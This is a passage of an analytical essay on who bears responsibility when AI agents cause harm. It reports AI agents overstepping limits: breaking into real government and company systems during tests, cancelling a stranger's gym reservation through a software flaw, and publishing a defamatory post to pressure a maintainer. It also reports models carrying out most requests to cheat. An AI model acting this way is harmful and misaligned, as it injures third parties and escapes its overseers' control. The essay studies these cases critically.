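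OpenAI's conduct after the breach is easier to judge. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. It said in the email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and said officials had learned of it almost three months after it happened. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response. Although nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in, people there decided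 when and how to report it, so the agent's autonomy does not excuse the four-week delay.

### Incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

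Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of anything, because the barrier that both companies relied on was missing. The instructions also set no limit on where to look. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. In this report's terms, Anthropic mostly faults what it did as an operator.

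That is largely right, but the designer's work made a difference too. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Even so, if training can produce a model that stops, designers have some control over how much harm follows from somebody else's mistake with a network connection.

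Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With this wording, the company accepts a duty to fix the problem, as in investigations that avoid blame, but leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's.

OpenAI had no such partner in its two cases, where it was designer, operator and user at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the roles were more divided. Anthropic had made the model, Claude Mythos 5, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

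More disclosures followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction on data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. Because these reports are public, a laboratory that has never had such an incident can no longer say that it had no reason to expect one.

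### When other people shape what the system does

Most AI models work outside the laboratory that made them, for people the designers will never meet. In these cases, the designers have better defenses against being held responsible for what the model does.

One difficulty for designers is that their models are general-purpose. The company that supplies the furniture shop's model may also supply it to hospitals and novelists. Gabison and Xian observe that providers cannot anticipate how others will deploy their systems, and that it is impractical to write instructions for every situation an agent might meet. A rule against ever calling a bed safe would have protected the shop's customer, but it would hinder an engineer using the model to write up an inspection.

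This defense works well for unusual uses but poorly for uses that the company advertises. A company that sells its model to online shops can expect questions about wobbly furniture and test for them. One reason Gabison and Xian give for placing liability on providers is that users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent, or to correct one they do detect.

Operators can also change a system after they receive it. Suppose the shop had trained the model further on ten years of messages from sales staff who hated accepting returns. The false answer about the bolt might then be due more to those messages than to anything the model company did. The company would be like a carmaker whose customer has replaced the brakes. But some model companies sell further training as a service, which makes them more like a carmaker that also sells replacement brakes, and such a carmaker would have to know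 which brakes fail and warn people.

Some designers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. They can't see what happens to the copies or recall them, and other people can train the safeguards away. Losing control doesn't necessarily end the designers' responsibility, because they knew when they published the weights that they were giving up control for good. They have to take all their care beforehand, since they can't correct mistakes later as a company that keeps its weights private sometimes can.

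Publishing a model's weights isn't necessarily careless. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the July attack, as OpenAI acknowledged. Whether publication is reasonable depends on what the model can do and how much it adds to what people could already download.

Designers have their strongest defense when someone deliberately misuses their system. If a burglar uses a ladder to climb through a window, nobody blames the company that made the ladder, because the burglar freely chose to do wrong. The same reasoning applies to a model company when a swindler uses its model to polish a scam letter. The defense is much weaker if the company knows that many swindlers use the model and a cheap safeguard would stop most of them.

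An agent's limited autonomy makes this defense available to its designers less often. A burglar who uses a ladder chooses both the goal and the means, but a person who uses an agent may choose only a harmless goal while the agent chooses harmful means, as it did when asked for research on medical spending. In such cases, no wrongdoer's choice comes between the designers' training of the agent and the harm. The more of the means an agent chooses, the fewer of its harmful choices its designers can blame on someone else, although Matthias concluded that makers become less responsible as machines choose more for themselves.

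## When are the operators responsible?

There are two main grounds for holding an operator responsible for what a system does. The operator chose where to use the system, and it can watch the system there and stop it. If a furniture shop uses a model to answer questions about bunk beds, for example, the model company can point out that the shop made that decision.

Within an operator's organization, the people who decide to use an AI system often leave the monitoring to someone else. The shop's managers launched the agent, but they may have told a junior employee to monitor it. After an accident, people tend to look first at whoever was monitoring the system.

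### Watching a system that works alone

The more a system does on its own, the less an operator can achieve by watching it, partly because people can't keep up with its speed. If the shop's agent holds ten thousand conversations a day and an employee needs two minutes to read one, the employee can read 240 in an eight-hour shift. The shop would need more than forty people to read everything, and they would be reading replies that customers had already received.

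People also stop paying attention when they watch a machine work properly for hours. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told the US Senate that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and often stop attending to the road. Sumwalt was then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A more reliable machine may be harder to supervise, because it makes too few mistakes to keep the watcher alert.

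A system may also have more information than its supervisor. Suppose a nurse oversees software that sets drug doses, and it chooses an unusually high one. This could be a mistake, or the software could have detected something about the patient that she missed. She isn't supervising the software if she never overrides it, but the hospital loses much of the benefit of having it if she overrides it whenever it surprises her.

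The shop is still responsible for choosing to deploy the agent. It had weeks to decide whether to use one and what to let it discuss. If anything, that choice matters more when supervision is weak. A shop that knows nobody can catch a bad answer in time has to satisfy itself beforehand that bad answers will be rare and not too harmful. Saying afterwards that it couldn't have stopped a bad answer is a poor excuse, because that was a reason not to launch the agent.

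The shop could object that its choice was badly informed. It has to rely on the model company for much of its information, and if the company hid bad test results, the shop has a real excuse. That excuse is much weaker if the shop never asked for the results or never tried the agent on last year's complaints.

Launching a system that will sometimes do harm can also be right. A hospital whose diagnostic software misses fewer cancers than its doctors should probably use it. When the software misses one, the hospital owes the patient an explanation, but it may have done nothing blameworthy. Each day that the shop leaves the agent running after a complaint about dangerous advice, however, it decides again to use the agent, knowing more than it did at launch.

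### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments liked the phrase, but it was unclear what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later offered the same idea as a remedy for the four responsibility gaps they identified.

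Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for this kind of control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on can affect what happens, but has no chance to think about it. Even a person who does think about it may misjudge what the machine can do.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control requires that the process behind a person's decision respond to reasons and be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory but count the machine as part of that process. They derive two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

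The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks the presence of children if two things are true:

- If there were children there, the system would report them.
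- If there were no children there, the system would not report any.

It must also track the commander's reasons, so that if the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the attack stops.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

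The reasons an AI system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws, which reflect the reasons of legislators, even when its owner is in a hurry. The reasons can also be bad. If, to gain an advantage, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is tracking her reasons and she is plainly to blame.

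*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter view, in which a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just to what motivates the person in charge. On that view, the commander's weapon is not under meaningful control. The paper also uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action, such as an intention to send this draft, and more distant ones. A system can track the close reasons perfectly and fail to track the distant ones. The shop's agent answered customers quickly and politely, as the shop wanted from minute to minute, but it failed the shop's larger aim of keeping them safe.

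Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility traces back to an earlier decision.

Van den Hoven had applied this idea to airliners, whose collision avoidance systems act within a split second. Pilots normally defer to such a system, but should sometimes overrule it. He argued that pilots must check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check for them. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. The furniture shop therefore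 has a duty to find out, before launching the agent, whether its staff could step in when a safety question came up.

On this account, an operator can also keep control of a system without watching every step. Asaro and others have argued that a human must approve each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because a commander can exercise control by deciding earlier where to send the weapon. But they doubt that official procedures are enough, since a commander may follow all of them and still not understand what the weapon will do.

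### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, so the company was both designer and operator. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 45 miles per hour, fast enough to cover about 370 feet in that time. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to act. Vasquez had been looking down towards her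 phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car by itself clearly failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to brake, whatever she is pushing, and the car did not respond to it. It did respond to a different reason, since the automated braking was off, according to Fortune (2019), to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

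Uber could answer that the system included Vasquez, and that the car and an attentive driver together would have stopped for Herzberg. The account allows this because it treats people as parts of the system. But Uber was then relying on its drivers to pay attention, and it needed evidence that they would. The NTSB found that Uber supervised its drivers ineffectively and lacked adequate ways to address their tendency to become complacent. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which, as Sumwalt told the Senate, removed a layer of safety.

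Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez had reason to know that people would hold her responsible, but she may have trusted the car too much. The engineers knew the car would not brake in an emergency, but they may have thought that was the driver's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders. The commanders accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this arguably leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody meets both parts of the condition.

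This conclusion seems premature for Tempe. The condition also covers people who were *in a position* to understand, and Uber's managers could have learned everything relevant by asking their own staff. If that is enough, responsibility traces to them. If it isn't, the lack of a fully informed person still doesn't excuse them, because they failed to take proper care when they ran the car on a public road without making sure that anyone met the condition.

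### What happened to the driver and the company

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. It also quotes Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that didn't put safety first.

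Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019) explained in a letter that her office, in a neighboring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

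This doesn't show that Uber was morally blameless. Prosecutors need to prove a particular crime, and it is easier to prove one against a person who was looking at a phone than against a company with a poor safety culture.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers. Elish compares these people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

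One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and said less about Airbus, which already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them.

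Elish also describes how official rules can produce this result. American regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot has malfunctioned. Yet decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long inactivity, and that their skills decline when a machine does most of the work.

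Her argument exposes a danger in the tracing condition, which is that an organization could seem to meet it by naming a person, training them for an afternoon and having them sign a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept this, because they require people who are technically and psychologically able to do what their role demands. But it can be hard to tell from the outside whether someone has real control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how drivers behave in partly automated cars with questionnaires about their sense of control. Both are useful because a driver might feel in control of a car that they could not stop in time.

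Elish doesn't claim that the people in her examples did nothing wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, control room staff shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, and the instrument they relied on misled them. Whether someone is a crumple zone depends on whether they could have done what their role required with the information, time and authority they had.

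Vasquez was partly responsible, because watching the road takes no special skill and she failed to do it. But Uber was relying on many drivers to stay alert through long, uneventful shifts, and it should have expected that one of them eventually would not. Uber was therefore to blame for a design in which a single lapse could kill someone. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, which was unfair. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in experiments on how people blame drivers.

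### Cars that need a driver and cars that don't

The usual scale for automated driving runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch constantly. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving in the conditions it is meant for, though at level 3 a person must be ready to take over when alerted. The owner of a private car is both operator and user.

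Level 2 systems are prone to the problem Elish describes. Sumwalt told the Senate that although Tesla said Autopilot was for highways without cross traffic, it let drivers turn it on elsewhere. After a driver died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the highway, the NTSB asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that the driver decides where to use them. A very similar fatal crash followed in 2019. A Florida jury later divided the fault for another Autopilot crash by percentage.

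Tesla has a point, because drivers do choose the road. But the company could have prevented the dangerous choice, since its cars could detect what kind of road they were on. A designer shares responsibility for the result when it leaves users a decision it could easily have made for them and expects some of them to get it wrong.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to step in immediately. Uber's test car would not have qualified, because it depended on that kind of monitoring.

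Once the government has authorised a car and its self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally cannot charge them with offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company responsible for the car under its authorisation answers to the regulator for the driving. The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding important safety information can be a crime. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

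The Act therefore matches responsibility to control better than the arrangement in Tempe did, because it doesn't blame people for failing to watch the road when they no longer have to. The handover is harder to get right. A car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, and if they don't do so in time, they lose their protection. Someone who has been reading for an hour will need more than a few seconds to understand what is happening on the road, so regulators will recreate the crumple zone if they allow too little time.

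### Waymo and the freeways

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver to blame. Waymo designs the driving system and operates the cars, while the passenger chooses only the destination. Under California's April 2026 rules, the police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. The rules let the department limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive.

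On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of them had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. The DMV objected to the cars' "recurring incursions" into "active construction zones". Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo must show it has fixed the problem before its cars can return.

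*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. That matters for judging how much harm the company has done, but the DMV was concerned with what Waymo's cars might do next. It could issue the order to limit that risk without finding that anyone had been hurt, that an engineer had made a mistake, or that anyone deserved blame.

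The history still affects how one should judge the company. After May, Waymo had reason to expect its cars to enter construction zones, even if it couldn't predict which closure they would enter. It may have made a reasonable attempt at a repair that failed. If so, its responsibility depends on how well it tested the repair before letting the cars back onto freeways.

Waymo also shows that an operator can keep a good deal of control without watching each car. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Waymo can change where its whole fleet drives overnight, while no taxi company could retrain all its human drivers that quickly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest restricting cars to roads they can handle as one way to keep them under meaningful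 control, since in their view designers may change a system's surroundings instead of the system itself.

Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car. The specialists will have roughly the job Vasquez had, and how safe they make the tests will depend on whether Waymo checks that they are paying attention.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its software in a much smaller case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied, but Air Canada's staff said the airline did not allow applications after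 purchase. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference in price.

Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted its chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal interpreted Air Canada's argument as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Even if the chatbot were a separate entity, that would not by itself excuse Air Canada, because companies are often liable for what their human employees tell customers.

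The tribunal found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted in Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, notes that the tribunal also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on what the chatbot wrote. Customers had no way of knowing that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

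This reasoning makes the chatbot's autonomy irrelevant. The tribunal did not ask how the chatbot worked or whether anyone at Air Canada could have predicted its answer, and it heard no evidence about who had designed it. The airline used the chatbot to answer customers' questions, and that was enough to make the airline responsible for its answers. The furniture shop used its agent in the same way. If the family sued, the shop would have a weak defence if it argued that the agent, rather than the shop, had told them the bed was safe.

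The case is a limited guide. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was small enough that neither side had much reason to call experts. The tribunal also found Air Canada liable for *negligent* misrepresentation, which, as Mondaq explains, required a failure to take reasonable care to ensure the information was accurate. An operator that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, read the complaints and corrected mistakes quickly could still argue that it was careful, even though the wrong answer was its own.

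## When are the users responsible?

Jake Moffatt only asked Air Canada's chatbot a question and trusted the answer, and the customer with the wobbling bunk bed did much the same. The customer could perhaps have been more suspicious, but neither set out to change anything in the world. Users are more responsible when they give an agent a task that affects other people, because they choose the goal and usually benefit. But they often let the agent choose the means, and the harm may come entirely from the means.

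### Asking a person and asking a machine

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave. He could tell his AI assistant to change the locks while the tenant is at work, which is illegal in most places. He could say, "I want her out by Friday, and I don't care how." Or he could ask the assistant to remind her that the rent is due, and the assistant could threaten to write to her employer.

If a landlord orders a human assistant to illegally evict a tenant by changing the locks, both are to blame, and the assistant's share doesn't reduce the landlord's. The landlord is just as much to blame if he gives the same order to an AI agent, which hires a locksmith. He chose the means as well as the goal, so the agent's autonomy hardly affects his responsibility. The designer may also be at fault if the model readily helps with illegal evictions. The main practical difference is that a human assistant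 might have refused.

The instruction "I don't care how" is harder to judge. A landlord who says this to a decent person can still count on her to stay within the law, because she knows what people generally find acceptable and could get into trouble herself. He is to blame if he knows she is ruthless, or if he is hinting that he would welcome a break-in. An AI agent can't get into trouble as she could, and the landlord usually has less evidence about which unspoken limits it will stay within, so he is taking a risk with the tenant's home if he doesn't state them.

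How big a risk the user takes depends partly on the goal. There are few lawful ways to get a tenant out by Friday, so the landlord should expect that an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds may use an unlawful one. Someone who asks just as vaguely for a cheap flight has much less reason to expect harm, because there are many lawful ways to find one.

A landlord who asks an assistant to remind a tenant about rent has made a harmless request. If a human assistant sends a threat instead, people blame her, and they blame the landlord only if he knew about her temper or should have. An AI agent can't be blamed as she can, but that doesn't mean her share of the blame passes to the landlord. He is at fault if the agent had done something similar before, or if he gave it access to the tenant's private details for no good reason. Otherwise the designer has more to explain than he does.

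### Cheating by dial

A user who wants a dishonest result might prefer to give a vague instruction, so that they can deny having asked for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested how people use such instructions. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for higher reported numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report them, and the experimenters varied how these participants could instruct the machine.

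| Who reported the roll | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each number | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Specified what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Chose which set of reports, honest or dishonest, it should learn from | About half |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

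Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a two, while those who used the dial could get the same lie without stating it. The pattern was similar whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to.

Participants who turned the dial from accuracy to profit knew enough to be responsible for the false reports, even though they never told the AI to lie, because choosing profit meant choosing less accuracy. If a vague instruction were an excuse in such cases, people who wanted to cheat could escape responsibility just by wording their requests carefully.

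The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday requests. Users seldom get a dial with honesty marked at one end, and a person who asks an agent for the best price may never have thought of cheating. Köbis and colleagues also measured what people chose, which doesn't establish why. Some may have wanted to avoid blame, while others may have felt that a machine's false report wasn't quite their own lie. The results therefore support blaming users for a vague goal when they could foresee what it would lead to, but don't show that most people who give vague instructions are trying to avoid blame.

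In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models complied much more often. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out 93%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

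A person who asks for a lie is equally dishonest whether they ask a human or a machine. But when the agents in the die-roll task were human, more than half of the requests for full cheating failed, so a user who turns to a machine loses a check that used to prevent a lot of harm. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings in the models' instructions could restore some of that check. Explicitly banning cheating in the particular task worked better than general reminders about ethics, though it usually didn't stop all the cheating. They tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often.

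### A place in a full fitness class

In 2026 an Australian named Andrew Bird wanted a place in a popular class at his gym. He had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and had connected it to Anthropic's Claude, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. He configured the agent and gave it the task, so he was both its operator and its user.

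The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes what happened, drawing on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News. The agent discovered that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations by trying it on the person in first place, and that the cancellation had gone through. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote. Bird told it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked whether users had permission to book or join a waitlist for somebody else, but not whether they had permission to cancel for somebody else.

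The story depends largely on Bird's own account and his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many people doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses.

If the account is right, Bird's responsibility depends partly on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation before or after he asked to move up. The Next Web reports that the cancellation came first, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it after his request. If it came first, Bird had asked only for a class, which nobody would take as a request to remove a stranger. If it came afterwards, his request to move up may have been at fault. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had explicitly asked to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that.

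Roth has a point because, unlike finding a cheap flight, moving from fourth to first on a waitlist requires the three people ahead to leave or drop behind. Bird may have hoped that the agent would find some priority scheme he had overlooked. A human assistant would probably have phoned the gym, learned that there wasn't one, and told him so. But if an assistant had crossed a stranger's name off the list at the front desk, most people would blame her far more than Bird, who had only asked if he could move up. Deleting somebody from a queue is also more serious than jumping it, so even a user who foresaw some unfairness might not have foreseen a deletion.

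Bird may also have already known that the agent had got around the gym's limit on early bookings. If so, he had evidence that it treated a gap in the software as permission, and he should have told it to stay within the gym's rules before he asked for anything else. As Affinda's head of AI, he was better placed than most people to see this. But OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes him as saying, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." When an agent presents what it has done as good news, its user has little sign that anything is wrong.

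Graham Barlow, a writer for the website TechRadar, now ends every request to an agent with a line that limits the agent to the options an ordinary user has and forbids irreversible actions without his approval. The Next Web quotes him as writing that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating." His line resembles the specific bans that worked best in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Adding such a line takes a few seconds, so users who know that agents may cheat have little excuse for leaving it out, though one can hardly expect it from users who have never heard of the problem.

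Bird was not the only person who could have prevented the cancellation. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually reject such behavior. If so, Bird could reasonably have expected his model to do the same, although Steinberger noted that the reports did not identify the exact model. The booking company had carelessly left the flaw in its software, which made the cancellation possible, but that didn't give anyone the right to take the stranger's place.

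Bird's actions afterwards are easier to judge, as OpenAI's were with the Medicare portal. He tried to reverse the cancellation. When that failed, he had the agent write to the software company about the flaw, and approved the email. But The Next Web reports that nobody seems to have contacted the person who lost their place. The agent had given Bird that person's user number, so he could have given it to the gym and asked them to restore the reservation.

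### The agent that attacked a programmer

Bird at least gave his agent specific errands and read its replies. The owner of an agent called "Crabby Rathbun", or MJ Rathbun, set out to see what it would do unsupervised.

In February 2026 the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement labeled "Good first issue", which marks tasks suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. Manita and Amari (2026) report in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that the project already banned contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting a "little fieldom". In *An AI Agent Published a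 Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts and ran through OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, and the owner rotated between several AI models. The owner apologized to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the attack or read it before publication.

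This claim may well be true, but it is a weak defense because the owner gave the agent a way to publish and arranged not to read what it published. A newspaper publisher who lets a new employee print articles without an editor seeing them can't use that to excuse a libel. The owner's ignorance was deliberate, like that of a model company that decides not to test its model.

Shambaugh's follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduces a personality file from the agent's setup, with instructions to hold strong opinions, push back, and not let people intimidate it. The owner thought the agent might have changed some of the lines itself. The instructions are vague, but an owner could easily foresee how an agent following them might respond to a rejection. If the agent wrote them, the owner is less to blame for the wording but still let a program that could publish under its own name rewrite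 its own personality file.

The isolated virtual machine protected the owner's files from the agent, but it did not protect anyone the agent might write about. Because matplotlib banned autonomous agents, the agent was breaking the project's rules even before it wrote about Shambaugh. Somebody who wants to send an agent to strangers' projects should find out whether those projects accept agents. The owner could easily have checked, or told the agent to check, and could have seen why this mattered without foreseeing the attack.

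The apology also means less because the owner is anonymous. Nobody could easily check the explanation Shambaugh received or impose any consequence on the person who gave it.

The agent also submitted code to SymPy, a free program for algebra, whose policy assumed a person was behind every contribution. On SymPy's mailing list, someone observed that "in the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed a change to the policy on February 13. Manita and Amari report that by May 7, SymPy had closed the proposed change without adopting it, and the issue was still open. Matplotlib's existing ban had worked, so it didn't need a new one. Of the six organizations in their comparison, only matplotlib and LLVM, which makes tools for building software, had rules that explicitly covered autonomous agents.

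LLVM requires contributors to read everything a language model has written for them before asking anyone to review it, and to answer questions about it. This could work better than searching for the owner after something goes wrong, because a person has to accept responsibility before the code is merged. The rule wouldn't have protected Shambaugh from the blog post, because the agent published it on its own site.

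### Crimes that no human intended

An agent with its own accounts can also hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a platform where agents offer people money for physical tasks. In one listing, an agent asked somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook expects agents will soon be able to plan a crime and divide it among workers who don't know what they are taking part in.

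Suppose a collector tells an AI agent to obtain a rare chair for as little money as possible. The agent finds one in a house whose owner is abroad. It gets a locksmith to open the door by saying the owner has lost the key, pays a driver to fetch the chair, and has a third person wrap and post it. The collector expected a bargain and the three workers believed their jobs were honest, so the chair was stolen without any human intending a theft.

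If a human had organized this theft, that person would clearly be to blame, since one person can commit a crime through others who know nothing of it. Here the organizer is an AI agent, and Krook argues that such agents lack the guilty mind these crimes require, that the workers may lack it too, and that the user never asked for anything illegal. It may therefore be unclear whether anyone is criminally responsible.

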